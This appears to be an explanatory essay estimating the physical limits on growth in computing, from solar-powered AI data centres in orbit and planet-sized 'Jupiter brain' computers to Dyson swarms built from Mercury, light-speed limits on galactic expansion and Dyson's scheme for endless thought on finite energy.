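*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes putting chips between the solar cells and the radiator in flat panels of 1 to 4 square metres. Each panel sheds heat from its own surface and needs no heavy cables or coolant pipes to connect separate structures. If such a panel absorbed 90% of the sunlight and radiated equally well from both faces, it would settle at about 58°C, cool enough for ordinary chips. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) proposes stringing many small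 computers along a tether, each with its own solar panels and radiator.

Heat alone therefore doesn't rule out data centres in orbit. It does make them large, and somebody has to lift all that surface.

### Launch, radiation and repair

The weight of a SpaceX satellite is uncertain. KALW's *Google's Project Suncatcher aims to put data centers in space* (2026) quotes an environmental group's figure of 4 tonnes. That may be too low, because the satellite has to carry more than 500 square metres of panels, a radiator and a rack of chips. If each 175-kilowatt satellite weighs 4 tonnes, enough satellites to total a gigawatt would weigh about 23,000 tonnes.

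Launch now costs $1,500 to $2,900 a kilogram, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?*, so lifting a gigawatt would cost $34 billion to $66 billion. The H100 chips for a gigawatt cost about $18 billion. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think launch prices may fall to $200 a kilogram by the mid-2030s, which would reduce the cost of lifting a gigawatt to under $5 billion.

9to5Google reports that Google expects launch at $200 a kilogram to cost about as much per kilowatt per year as electricity does on the ground. The figures above support this. Spread over five years, that launch price comes to about $900 per kilowatt per year, and a kilowatt on the ground costs roughly the same at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. At today's launch prices, the orbital figure is about 8 to 15 times as high. Matching the cost of electricity on the ground would bring only a modest benefit, since electricity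 makes up about a tenth of the cost of running a model. The main advantage of orbit would be faster deployment, if rockets were easier to get than grid connections.

Rocket launches are hard to get in late 2026. A Vulcan rocket failed on 15 November, and Vulcan may stay grounded for months, while SpaceX has had to pause Falcon 9 launches from Florida for at least six weeks, according to Saxena. *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres* (Dina, 2026) reports that Starcloud has difficulty booking launches for after the Falcon 9 retires in 2028. Newcomer's *The New Space Race* reports that another start-up, Cowboy Space, has decided to design its own rocket, which would carry five racks of chips at a time. If each rack draws as much power as a GB300 rack, launching a gigawatt of chips would take about 1,400 flights.

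Under its licence, SpaceX would go from half a million satellites in 2038 to a million in 2040, which means launching a million tonnes a year. Rockets that each lifted 100 tonnes would have to make 27 flights a day. The astronomer Aaron Boley told KALW that each ton in orbit takes ten to thirty tons of fuel, so these flights would burn 10 to 30 million tonnes a year and leave much of the exhaust in the upper atmosphere.

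Chips in orbit have to survive radiation, which can flip a bit from 0 to 1 or back. Google exposed its chips to a particle beam equivalent to a five-year dose, and restarting them could usually clear the errors. This is encouraging, but a test on the ground can't reproduce all the conditions in orbit, which is why Google launched the prototype. *Space AI* (2025) points out that dust and debris also slowly wear down the solar panels.

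A technician on the ground can replace a broken part in minutes, but a failed component in orbit may mean losing a satellite's whole rack. At the present pace of improvement, a new chip does about five times as much work as a five-year-old chip using the same power. To upgrade, an operator on the ground can install new chips in the same building, while a satellite operator also has to launch new panels and radiators. If satellites last five years, a constellation of a million needs 200,000 replacements every year.

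### Links between satellites and room in orbit

Google keeps its satellites close together because a laser beam spreads as it travels, so a receiver of a given size catches less light the farther away it is. Light crosses a cluster 2 kilometres wide in about 7 microseconds, which is short enough for chips in different satellites to share a good deal of work.

Capacity is a greater problem than delay. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* gives a capacity of 1.6 trillion bits a second for a link in Google's design. A site training a model with 16 trillion parameters would need 160 seconds to send the data for a single update over one such link, while one modern switch on the ground needs 5 seconds. Training frontier models would take many links in parallel.

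Answering users' questions in orbit is easier than training a large model there, because a model that fits on one rack can run on one satellite, and sending text takes little bandwidth. SpaceX's constellation seems better suited to this than to large training runs. Google still lists high-bandwidth links to the ground among its unsolved problems.

Useful orbits are crowded compared with the "infinite real estate" of space that SpaceX has advertised. The European Space Agency counted 16,910 satellites in January 2026, and SpaceX wants to add 59 times as many. *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Amazon, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society asked the FCC to reject the plan, with objections that included collisions and failed disposals. SpaceX promised to test each satellite at a low altitude before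 raising it. The FCC allowed only about half the maximum altitude SpaceX had requested, and has yet to decide how the company may dispose of satellites above 600 kilometres.

The advocates agree on what they want to escape, but they would run into different limits next.

| Advocate | Shortage that orbit should relieve | What would limit growth instead |
|---|---|---|
| Google | electricity, land and water on the ground | launch price, then the capacity of the links |
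| SpaceX | electricity; also sites and water | rocket flights, then room in orbit |
| Starcloud | energy infrastructure | launches it can book from other companies |
| Zhu and Zhu | Earth's capacity to shed heat | radiator area and distance from Earth |

A shortage of rocket flights counts as a shortage of time, because companies can build more rockets. Crowded orbits and the area radiators need are limits of space. None of the plans to run chips in orbit relieves the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, because a chip needs as much of it there as on the ground. As long as memory is the main limit, moving chips to orbit will not increase the number that can run.

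### Heat that comes back to Earth

Zhu and Zhu want to use space as a "thermal quarantine zone" for computing, and they ask whether a data centre would run long enough to make up for the heat of its launch. It would, because burning even 30 tonnes of methane and oxygen per tonne of payload releases only as much heat as a SpaceX satellite's computers give off in about three months.

Data centres in low orbit, however, still heat Earth. For each watt of electricity, a satellite's panels absorb about 3.6 watts of sunlight that would otherwise have missed Earth. The satellite emits all of it as infrared, from the panels or the radiator. At the altitudes in SpaceX's licence, Earth is close enough to intercept between a fifth and a quarter of this radiation, even if all the surfaces are edge-on to the ground. This adds between 0.7 and 0.9 watts of heat to Earth per watt of computing. A nuclear-powered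 data centre on the ground adds about 3 watts, but one that runs on solar panels on fairly dark land adds only about 0.5.

The planned constellation would barely warm Earth. Its 175 gigawatts would add less than 0.2 terawatts of heat, and it takes 640 terawatts to warm Earth by one degree. An industry thousands of times larger would have a significant effect, but it could move its satellites to geostationary orbit, 36,000 kilometres up, where less than 1% of their heat would reach Earth. Each signal would then take at least 0.12 seconds to reach the ground, and every kilogram would cost more to launch.

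## A single computer the size of a planet

Unlike flat panels in orbit, a compact machine gets harder to cool as it grows, and signals take longer to cross it. Both problems would be severe in a "Jupiter brain", a hypothetical computer as large as a planet. Members of a futurist mailing list discussed the idea in the early 1990s as a possible way to run minds made of software. *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (Sandberg, 1999) includes calculations for such a machine, which we can use to check which resource would limit it.

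### Zeus, a ball of diamond

The design he calls Zeus is a ball of nearly solid, diamond-like carbon with a radius of 9,000 kilometres, 1.4 times Earth's. A shield around it keeps out radiation and carries radiators, and fusion reactors outside the shield supply the power. The carbon would have to come from the cores of giant planets or from stars.

| Property | Zeus |
|---|---|
| Mass | 1e25 kg, or 1.8 Earths |
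| Temperature | 4 kelvin |
| Power | 10 gigawatts |
| Memory | up to 1e47 bits |
| Time for light to travel from centre to surface | 0.03 seconds |

Zeus is nearly as large as a solid diamond ball can be. Sandberg estimates that one with a radius above 9,760 kilometres would crush the chemical bonds at its centre. A less dense structure could be larger, since halving the density doubles the possible radius and quadruples the mass. A ball as wide as Jupiter would have to be about half as dense as water.

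Most of Zeus is wiring. Its processing units, or nodes, are 0.3 millimetres across, which is how far light travels in the picosecond (a trillionth of a second) needed for one switching step. Each node has 100 links to other nodes. On average, one of these leads to a distant part of the ball and is about 12,000 kilometres long but only a tenth of a micrometre thick. Together, the long links take up 2,200 times as much room as the nodes, which fit into a surface layer 1,350 metres thick.

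Sandberg gives Zeus 5e37 nodes, but a layer with these dimensions has room for only about 5e28. If each node does one operation per picosecond, Zeus performs 5e40 operations a second instead of his 1e49, though a node could contain many processors. His memory figure also looks too high, because the layer would hold about 7e45 bits at 5e21 bits per cubic centimetre, the storage density he takes from nanotechnology.

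Zeus is heavier than Earth but would draw only ten gigawatts, about ten times as much as the computers at New Carlisle. It could not use more, because at 4 kelvin its surface can't radiate any more heat. Unless somebody adds radiators or lets the machine warm up, its limit is space, specifically surface area, and another power station would not let it compute any more.

### One slow mind or many fast ones

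Jupiter is 143,000 kilometres wide, so light needs about 0.48 seconds to cross it. A 1-gigahertz processor completes 480 million cycles in that time. If every step of a calculation depended on a result from the far side, the machine would complete about two steps a second. Faster processors would not help, just as they don't help a training run at the latency wall.

Sandberg measures this problem with the ratio

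S = L/(vt),

where L is the size of the machine, v the speed of its signals and t the time one processing step takes. If S is about 1, each part waits roughly one step for news from elsewhere. The human brain is near this value, since it is about 10 centimetres long, its signals travel at 100 metres a second and its neurons need about a millisecond per step. For Zeus as a whole, S is about 4e10, so a node could take 40 billion steps while it waited for a distant result.

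A faster machine must therefore be smaller if its parts have to stay synchronised. With steps of one nanosecond, it can be at most 30 centimetres across. Sandberg estimates that a human-like mind running at normal speed could extend over 30,000 kilometres before delays slowed it down, so it would fit into Zeus. A mind that thought 1,000 times as fast would have to fit within 30 kilometres, and one that thought a million times as fast within 30 metres. By the same estimate, a single mind spread over all of Jupiter would think at about a fifth of human speed.

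The alternative is to let the parts work separately. Human brains already do this to some extent. Fast, simple parts handle most perception and movement, and slower parts combine their results when needed. Sandberg suggests that a larger mind could have many more such levels. His later blog post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, uses this idea to answer the claim that very fast minds would ignore the outside world because it would hardly seem to move. The universe might seem frozen to individual members of a fast civilisation, while the civilisation as a whole reacted slowly enough to deal with it.

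How useful a planet-sized computer would be depends on the task. It could answer trillions of separate questions at once, but most of its processors would contribute nothing to one long chain of reasoning.

Communication also takes energy. Sending a bit through a link takes at least kT joules, where T is the link's noise temperature. Zeus has 5e28 nodes and 2.5e30 links, so if all this energy turned into heat, 10 gigawatts would be enough to send only about 72 bits a second through each link at 4 kelvin. Sandberg expects that the machine could recover most of the energy, reducing the loss by perhaps a few orders of magnitude. Even a thousandfold reduction would allow only 72,000 bits a second per link, which is very little for nodes that switch a trillion times a second.

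### Heat from the volume, cooling from the surface

Suppose a ball of radius r produces P watts of heat in each cubic metre. Its total heat is P times its volume, 4πr³/3, while it can radiate at most σT⁴ from each square metre of its surface, 4πr². The two balance when

P = 3σT⁴/r.

At 300 kelvin, each square metre of surface radiates 459 watts. A ball with a radius of 1 kilometre can therefore produce about 1.4 watts of heat per cubic metre without getting hotter, and one with Jupiter's radius can produce only 0.00002 watts per cubic metre. The human brain produces about 14,300 watts per cubic metre.

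The next table gives the largest radius, calculated from the formula, for the power densities in *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*. The last column assumes 3,600 kelvin, roughly the melting point of the most heat-resistant ordinary materials. Quantum dots are specks of semiconductor small enough to hold single electrons.

| What fills the ball | Watts per cubic metre | Largest radius at 300 K | Largest radius at 3,600 K |
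|---|---|---|---|
| Processor chips | 100 million | 0.014 mm | 29 cm |
| Quantum-dot circuits at full speed | 62,000 | 2.2 cm | 460 m |
| Circuits with the brain's power density | 14,300 | 10 cm | 2 km |
| Quantum-dot circuits at 3% of full speed | 62 | 22 m | 460 km |

Pumps can carry heat to radiators much larger than the ball's surface, but the pipes take up room. The blog post assumes that each square metre of pipe carries away 100,000 watts. By its formula, full-speed quantum-dot circuits could then fill only about 0.5% of a ball with a radius of 1 kilometre. (The post gives 0.1%, which doesn't follow from the formula.) At 3% of full speed, they could fill 86%. In larger balls, the share falls roughly in inverse proportion to the radius. Pumping therefore makes volume the limit instead of surface area, and it lengthens delays by spreading the processors further apart.

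Cutting the machine into pieces is easier, because a thousand small balls have ten times the surface of one large ball with the same total volume. The post concludes that asteroid-sized computers are far easier to build than planet-sized ones, and that any planet-sized machine would have to compute reversibly or consist mostly of storage.

### Less heat at the price of speed

An ordinary circuit charges a wire to represent a 1 and drains it to represent a 0, and the energy of the charge turns into heat. A reversible circuit takes in about as much power, but it moves the charge gradually and returns most of the energy to its power supply. According to *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026), about a dozen research programmes have made test chips that work this way.

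*RENESIS* (2026), which presents software for designing these circuits, explains that the charge can return only if the circuit undoes its intermediate results, which takes extra wires and steps. If the circuit discards a bit instead, it loses the whole switching energy, far more than the Landauer limit. Present designs are also bulky. *ZettaLith* (2025) reports that one by Vaire Computing needs resonators about 34 micrometres across, each taking up the space of tens of thousands of ordinary transistors.

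The main cost is speed. A circuit wastes less energy if it moves charge more slowly, but the longer it takes, the more charge leaks away. *Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible Computing* (2021) adds the two losses together. Leaving constant factors aside, the share of the signal's energy lost in each cycle is

τ₁/t + t/τ₂,

where t is the switching time, τ₁ is the time the circuit needs to settle, and τ₂ is the time it can hold its state before leakage destroys it. The loss is smallest when t is the square root of τ₁τ₂. If a circuit settles in a picosecond and holds its state for a microsecond, it should switch in a nanosecond, and it loses 0.2%. To lose only a tenth as much, it must hold its state 100 times as long and switch ten times as slowly.

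*Time, Space, and Energy in Reversible Computing* points out another limit to slowing down. Even if switching took no extra time, a computation would need more and more steps to approach the smallest possible number of erased bits.

Slowing down can be worthwhile for a large machine. At half speed, each operation wastes half as much energy and the machine does half as many operations a second, so heat production per unit volume falls to a quarter. A ball that cools only from its surface can then have four times the radius and 64 times the volume, and do 32 times as much computing. But it becomes less of a single machine, because it contains eight times as many synchronised regions, even though each can be twice as wide.

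To stay within 10 gigawatts, Zeus's layer of nodes can produce only about 7 billionths of a watt per cubic metre. If quantum-dot circuits produce 62,000 watts per cubic metre at full speed, they would have to run about 3 million times more slowly, cutting Zeus from 5e40 operations a second to about 2e34. Even this works only if hardly any charge leaks away. At 300 kelvin, the surface could radiate 470 petawatts, so the circuits would have to slow down only about 430-fold. But the reactors would then have to supply more than twice as much power as all the sunlight that reaches Earth, and energy could well become the limiting resource.

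Correcting errors also produces heat, because it erases the information about what went wrong, and erasing each bit releases at least the Landauer limit. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (Reilly and Lloyd, 2025) shows that even a reversible computer needs blank bits for error correction, in proportion to the length of the computation. Zeus has 7e45 bits of memory and enough power to erase 2.6e32 bits a second, so it can tolerate one error per bit about every 850,000 years.

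Sandberg also calculates how large a ball could be if error correction were its only source of heat. In his example, causes such as cosmic rays corrupt each bit about once every million seconds. With 1e18 bits per cubic metre, the ball could have a radius of over a billion kilometres before it overheated. With 5e27 bits per cubic metre, the density of his molecular memory, the same formula gives a radius of only about 300 metres. A planet-sized memory therefore has to store its bits sparsely or have an extremely low error rate.

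### The outer limits of physics

Physics also sets limits on computers of any design. In 1962 Hans-Joachim Bremermann argued that a mass m can process at most mc²/h bits a second, where h is the Planck constant, or 1.4e50 for one kilogram. *Quantum speed limits* (2017), a review, notes that physicists have largely disputed his use of the uncertainty principle.

Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin gave a stricter proof in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*. A system with average energy E above its lowest possible level needs at least h/(4E) seconds to change into a state completely distinguishable from its starting one. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) finds that a system cannot reach this speed if noise leaves it some chance of being in any of its possible states. If *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* is right, the theorem limits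 a computer's speed only with further assumptions about space.

Jacob Bekenstein's 1981 bound limits the memory of a sphere of radius R that contains energy E to 2πER/(ħc ln 2) bits. For one kilogram in one litre, this is about 1.6e42 bits.

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Seth Lloyd calculates that a hypothetical laptop with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre could perform at most 5e50 operations a second. It could store 2e31 bits, far fewer than Bekenstein's bound allows. To use all this memory, it would have to turn its whole mass into radiation at nearly 600 million kelvin. Even if only one operation in 10 billion went wrong, removing the errors would take about 4e26 watts, as much as the Sun emits. If the laptop's atoms stayed intact and each stored one bit, its speed would fall to about 1e40 operations a second.

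The next table compares these limits with Zeus, using the corrected number of nodes and amount of memory.

| Limit | What it bounds | Ceiling for Zeus | Zeus as designed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bremermann | bits processed per second by a given mass | 1e75 | 5e40 |
| Margolus-Levitin | operations per second with a given energy | 5e75 | 5e40 |
| Bekenstein | bits stored in a given size with a given energy | 2e75 | 7e45 |
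| Landauer | bits erased per second with 10 gigawatts at 4 kelvin | 2.6e32 | up to 2.6e32 |

Only the Landauer limit affects the design. At 5e40 operations a second, no more than one operation in about 200 million could erase a bit. The other limits are at least 29 orders of magnitude away, mainly because their calculation includes the energy contained in the atoms' mass, which does no computing.

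A single transistor also operates far below the physical limits. Reilly and Lloyd put the energy of one transistor operation at about 1e-16 joules. With that energy, the Margolus-Levitin theorem would allow 6e17 operations a second, 100 million times the speed of a 5-gigahertz chip. Each transistor operation moves millions of electrons, whereas a computer at the limit would use a single particle for each bit. Heat, wiring and leakage stop engineers long before they reach that limit. Markov adds that the difficulties new technologies run into may be signs of limits nobody has identified yet, so the real limit could be much lower.

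### Smart's case for shrinking

The futurist John Smart thinks advanced intelligence will get smaller. He recalls presenting this "transcension hypothesis" at a Royal Society conference in 2010 in *The Goodness of the Universe* (Smart, 2021). Messerly quotes its core claim in *The “Transcension Hypothesis” and the “Fermi Paradox”* (2016), which is that civilisations use space, time, energy and matter ever more densely and efficiently until they reach "a black-hole-like destination".

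Signals have less far to travel in a smaller computer. Centauri Dreams describes a similar argument by the philosopher Clément Vidal, in which the speed of light stops being a hindrance at small scales and the final barrier is the Planck scale, about 1.6e-35 metres. Universe Today's *Beyond Fermi's Paradox XI* discusses how the hypothesis would also explain why we see no aliens, since mature civilisations would have disappeared from view.

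Smart is right that a fast, unified mind has to be small, but shrinking a computer makes it harder to cool. If its radius halves and its power stays the same, its temperature rises by 41%, for example from 300 to 424 kelvin.

Delays may not shrink relative to thinking speed either. Sandberg's densest design, Chronos, is a ball of quark matter with a radius of 100 kilometres. Its components would switch states on the timescale of nuclear reactions, so the ratio S is about 3e20, billions of times higher than in Zeus. Chronos is almost certainly impossible, because its core has a mass of 5e35 kilograms, which would form a black hole at any radius below about 740,000 kilometres.

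A black hole would make a poor computer for most purposes. Lloyd calculated that compressing his laptop into one would leave its speed unchanged but cut its memory from 2e31 bits to 4e16. In exchange, every bit could communicate with every other in about the time it takes to change one. That would help with a long chain of steps, but not with work that many processors can share.

A black hole computer may also be impossible to use. Reilly and Lloyd find that a black hole would produce more errors than it could store unless its error rate were tiny, less than one in about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations for a mass of one kilogram. The results would come out scrambled in its faint radiation, and decoding them might be as hard as breaking a strong cipher.

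The weakest part of the hypothesis is its claim that almost every civilisation ends up this way. Smart, quoted in Mind Matters' *The Aliens Exist—But Evolved Into Virtual Reality at a Nanoscale* (2020), calls civilisations that stay in normal space "developmental failures" and expects them to be very rare. They would have to be very rare for the hypothesis to explain the silence, because a single expanding civilisation might be visible across a galaxy. But the advantages of small computers don't show that a civilisation would stop expanding. It could make each computer as small as possible and still want more of them, and each additional one would need energy and a surface from which to shed heat.

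## Using all the light of the Sun, and growth beyond it

A civilisation that keeps building computers will eventually need more power than its planet can supply, however small those computers are. The Sun emits 3.8e26 watts, and less than one part in two billion of that light reaches Earth. World energy use, now about 20 terawatts, could double about 44 times before it equalled the Sun's output. Binder's solar panels on all the land would supply enough power for the first eight doublings, and the power for the other 36 would have to be collected in space.

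A Dyson sphere is a structure that catches most of a star's light. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed the idea in 1960. A rigid shell would be unstable, so most designs are Dyson swarms, which consist of many separate collectors in orbit. Forethought estimates that going from Earth's sunlight to the Sun's full output would add about 9 orders of magnitude to the number of chips the economy could run. With better software, better chips and growth on Earth, the total comes to 32 orders of magnitude of effective compute, or about 106 doublings. At one doubling a year, this growth would take just over a century.

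### How much matter a swarm needs

A sphere around the Sun at Earth's distance has an area of 2.8e23 square metres. Mercury, the smallest planet, has a mass of 3.3e23 kilograms, so it could supply about 1.2 kilograms for every square metre, about ten times the mass of the same area of plastic film a tenth of a millimetre thick. Mercury is about 70% metal and 30% silicate rock, with little carbon for plastic, so the collectors would probably be thin metal mirrors that concentrate sunlight on a much smaller area of solar cells or heat engines.

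Computers are much heavier than mirrors. If a SpaceX satellite weighs 4 tonnes and has 500 square metres of panels, it weighs 8 kilograms per square metre of panel, and a full swarm of such satellites would need nearly seven times the mass of Mercury. Copper would run out even sooner. If data centres need 30 tonnes of copper per megawatt, those using a third of the Sun's light would contain copper equal to almost two-thirds of Earth's mass. Matter would therefore limit a swarm of machines like those of 2026. Energy would be the limit only if engineers could make the machines very light and build them mostly from common elements such as iron and silicon.

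Heat also determines how large the swarm has to be. A single panel in space radiates from both faces, but inside a complete swarm, heat radiated inward hits collectors on the far side, so all the heat must eventually leave through the outer surface. A swarm at Earth's distance from the Sun that turned all the Sun's light into heat would settle at about 120°C. At Mercury's distance, it would reach about 360°C. To stay at 27°C, the swarm would have to be 1.7 times as wide as Earth's orbit. Mercury's entire mass, spread over a sphere that size, would provide only 0.4 kilograms per square metre.

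A colder swarm could compute more with the same light, because erasing a bit at the Landauer limit takes less energy at a lower temperature. But halving the temperature requires 16 times the surface area and only doubles the number of bits the swarm can erase.

### Taking Mercury apart

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes how robots could build a swarm out of Mercury. It assumes that people will eventually be able to copy anything that happens in nature and automate any task. In his talk *The far future of intelligent life*, Armstrong calls taking planets apart the conservative assumption, compared with the more daring one of relying on super-materials that would make it unnecessary.

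In their design, half of Mercury's mass becomes mirrors that orbit at Mercury's distance from the Sun. A sphere of that radius has 6.7 times less area than one at Earth's distance, so the mirrors can weigh 3.9 kilograms per square metre, as much as a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. They could be much thinner. A film a thousandth of a millimetre thick would take about a thousandth of the planet's mass, plus struts.

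Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for capturing the Sun's light starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Sunlight there delivers about 9,000 watts per square metre, and they assume that a third of it becomes useful power, which gives 3 gigawatts. A tenth of this power launches material into space, which takes about 9 million joules per kilogram. The rest is used to break chemical bonds and process the material, or is lost. Only half of the material is suitable for collectors, and factories take five years to make them and put them into orbit. The new collectors beam power back to Mercury to launch more material.

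On these assumptions, one square kilometre of collectors can power the lifting of 33 kilograms a second. In five years that is 5.3 million tonnes, enough for about 670 square kilometres of new collectors. Six such multiplications would produce enough collectors to enclose the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that the robots would need 31 years and 85 days to take the planet apart, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years.

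Time limits this scheme far more than energy does. A collector takes 2.7 days to generate the energy used to make it, but five years to arrive. The equation relating payback and delay in Binder's solar economy implies that halving the delay would raise the growth rate by about 77%, while halving the energy payback time would raise it by only 12%.

The five-year delay is also one of the most doubtful assumptions. The scheme has to process hundreds of times as much material in each cycle as in the one before, yet its energy budget includes nothing for building the extra mines, launchers and factories. Armstrong and Sandberg also point out that Mercury's surface contains less iron than its core, so the first collectors may have to use other materials, and say they don't know how the robots would cool the core as they dug into it.

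Heat from the launchers may be an even bigger problem. Lifting all of Mercury into space takes about 1.8e30 joules, which the Sun emits in 80 minutes. If launchers on the surface wasted a tenth of their power, and the surface could get as hot as 1,000 kelvin, radiating the waste heat would take about 1,500 years. Radiators much larger than the planet would shorten this, but they would have to be built first. A lack of surface area could therefore delay the project much more than the five-year cycle does.

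Orbits get crowded too. The collectors need orbits with different tilts to catch light in every direction. Where two orbits cross, collectors can collide at speeds comparable to their orbital speed, which is 48 kilometres a second at Mercury's distance. Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025), which discusses work by the astronomer Brian Lacki, notes that only a limited number of belts fit into a swarm without crossing. Armstrong and Sandberg expect small course corrections to be enough to avoid collisions, and their plan doesn't require the swarm to catch all the light.

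Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls their work a striking example of exploratory engineering, the study of what known physics allows people to build. Such studies have sometimes been right. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed that liquid-fuel rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. Epoch AI admits that it chose its examples to make this point. It also complains that almost nobody has estimated how long AI systems of a given ability would take to develop a technology such as the Dyson sphere. The 31 years are counted from when the robots and factories already work, so we can learn little from them about when a swarm could be ready.

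### Where exponential growth meets the speed of light

Once a civilisation uses all the Sun's light, it needs other stars to keep growing. The Milky Way has about 100 billion. If the civilisation's energy use doubled every year, it would need all of them within 37 years, but light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. In 37 years, nothing sent from the Sun can get farther than 37 light-years, and a sphere of that radius contains fewer than a thousand stars.

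If a civilisation expands in every direction at the speed of light, its radius after t years is t light-years. The number of stars inside is proportional to the volume, and so to t³. The number of stars therefore grows at a yearly rate of 3/t, which is 3% after 100 years and 0.3% after 1,000. Exponential growth needs a constant rate, so the civilisation's growth must eventually slow to this falling rate, however fast it builds at each new star.

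Nachtrieb and Smith call the point where this happens the "Asimov limit". If energy use grows at a rate r, the boundary has to move faster than light once its radius exceeds 3c/r, where c is the speed of light. The table below applies their formulas, which assume evenly spread stars, to three growth rates.

| Growth in energy use | Years to the Sun's full output | Radius at which light speed becomes the limit | Years to reach that radius |
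|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1% a year, the average since 1964 | 1,430 | 140 light-years | 1,930 |
| 15% a year | 204 | 20 light-years | 237 |
| One doubling a year | 44 | 4.3 light-years | 45 |

An economy that doubled every year would reach the limit about half a year after it used up the Sun's light. The radius of 4.3 light-years is roughly the distance to the nearest other star, so the economy would have to slow down before it had taken over a second star. Slower growth can stay exponential over a larger region, but even growth of 2.1% a year would stop being exponential within a tiny part of the galaxy.

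In reality, growth would slow even more. The Milky Way's disc is only about 1,000 light-years thick, so once a civilisation had filled that thickness, it could expand only sideways, and the number of stars it had reached would grow with the square of time. Ships are also slower than light, and robots would need time to build a swarm at each new star, although even 31 years is short compared with the thousands of years most journeys would take.

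Distance also makes it harder to use the new stars together. In a civilisation 1,000 light-years wide, the answer to a question would take up to 2,000 years to arrive, far longer than any delay within a planet-sized mind. Stars that far apart could power separate computers, but hardly a single computer that needed the result of each step before starting the next.

### Probes to other galaxies

Energy would hardly limit even a project to reach other galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine launching machines directly at every galaxy within reach instead of moving from star to star. Each machine weighs 30 grams and would copy itself using material from the asteroids or planets it found. In one version, a fixed launcher near the Sun accelerates a 15-tonne probe carrying the machine to 80% of the speed of light, so the probe's fusion rocket needs fuel only for slowing down.

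Sending two such probes to each of 762 million galaxies takes 1.4e30 joules. A Dyson swarm that turned a third of the Sun's light into power could supply this in six hours, even if the launcher wasted half of it. The 30-gram weight is a guess, based partly on acorns, which weigh about a gram and grow into trees that make more acorns. If the machine weighed 500 tonnes, like a design from 1980, the launch would take 11,400 years of the swarm's output. That is still short compared with the billions of years needed to reach the most distant galaxies.

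The universe is expanding at an accelerating rate, so many of the galaxies we can see are already out of reach, and more will become so. The next table shows how much of the universe probes could reach at different speeds. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) estimates the mass in the last column. The distances are those of today.

| Speed | Greatest distance (billion light-years) | Galaxies within reach | Mass within reach (kg) |
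|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 4.0 | 116 million | 6.3e50 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 762 million | 4.2e51 |
| 99% | 13.3 | 4.1 billion | 2.3e52 |

About 85% of this mass is dark matter, which nobody knows how to use. Planets, asteroids and other condensed matter make up only about one part in 85,000. But our galaxy has enough matter to keep building for a very long time, so distance and the time to cross it would limit growth first.

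### Too few atoms for 8,200 more years

In *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky argues that today's rate of economic growth can't continue for long by historical standards. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for another 8,200 years, it would become about 3e70 times as large. The galaxy probably contains fewer than 1e70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy. *This can go on pt 1 the simmer scenario*, a reply that otherwise defends continued growth, agrees that growing by 2% a year for that long is unfeasible.

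One objection is that an economy can grow in value without using more atoms, since people might keep finding better music, medicine or ways to live. Karnofsky discusses this objection in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*. His calculation alone doesn't refute it, because the number of atoms limits economic value only if the value each atom can provide is also limited.

Such a limit may exist for computing. Lloyd's ceiling is 5e50 operations a second for each kilogram. The Milky Way has a mass of about 1.5 trillion Suns, so it could perform at most about 1.5e93 operations a second. All the AI chips sold up to early 2026 can together do about 1.5e22 FLOP/s. Computing could therefore grow by a factor of 1e71 at most, which would take about 8,300 years at 2% a year, almost the same period as Karnofsky's. At the 2.3-fold annual growth that Epoch AI projects for AI computing capacity,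 it would take less than 200 years.

Both results are generous, because growth that depended on more energy would reach the light-speed limit much earlier. In Nachtrieb and Smith's model, energy use growing at its historical rate would reach it after 1,930 years, when nearly all of the galaxy's atoms were still out of reach.

### Endless thought on finite energy

A civilisation that has stopped growing could still try to make its energy last. In *Time Without End*, Dyson (1979) argued that life could continue for ever on a finite store of energy if the universe kept expanding and cooling.

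Dyson assumed that a mind depends on its structure rather than on the material it is made of. A copy running at half the temperature would then have the same thoughts at half the speed and use a quarter of the power, so each thought would take half as much energy. Dyson acknowledged that nobody could test this rule by experiment.

Suppose a civilisation uses half of its energy in one active period, a quarter in the next at half the temperature, and an eighth in the one after that at a quarter of the original temperature. Each period contains the same number of thoughts, although it lasts twice as long as the one before. Infinitely many such periods would together use no more than the original store of energy.

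The civilisation also has to sleep between these periods. At very low temperatures a radiator becomes too transparent to follow the usual fourth-power law, and the most heat it can shed is proportional to the cube of its temperature. Halving the temperature cuts the heat a mind produces to a quarter, but it cuts the heat the mind can radiate to an eighth. Below a certain temperature, a mind that never rested would therefore overheat. Dyson's solution was to hibernate for long periods while continuing to radiate. In a recorded interview, he said that distant neighbours could stay in touch by radio, because they would have unlimited time to wait as their messages got slower and slower.

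Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, reject the scheme. Their most important objection is that the expansion of the universe appears to be accelerating. In such a universe, the horizon beyond which nothing can reach us gives off faint radiation whose temperature never falls below a fixed minimum. Sandberg and colleagues put this minimum at 2.7e-30 kelvin, which the background radiation will reach in about 1.4 trillion years. Erasing a bit will then still take at least 2.6e-53 joules, so one joule could power only a finite number of erasures, about 4e52.

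Krauss and Starkman also argue that nobody could collect infinite energy in any kind of expanding universe. Even if machines used all the energy they gathered to build more machines, each machine's gravity would attract matter only from a limited region, because expansion eventually carries everything else away. Long hibernation fails because it requires an alarm clock, which takes some power to run and eventually breaks.

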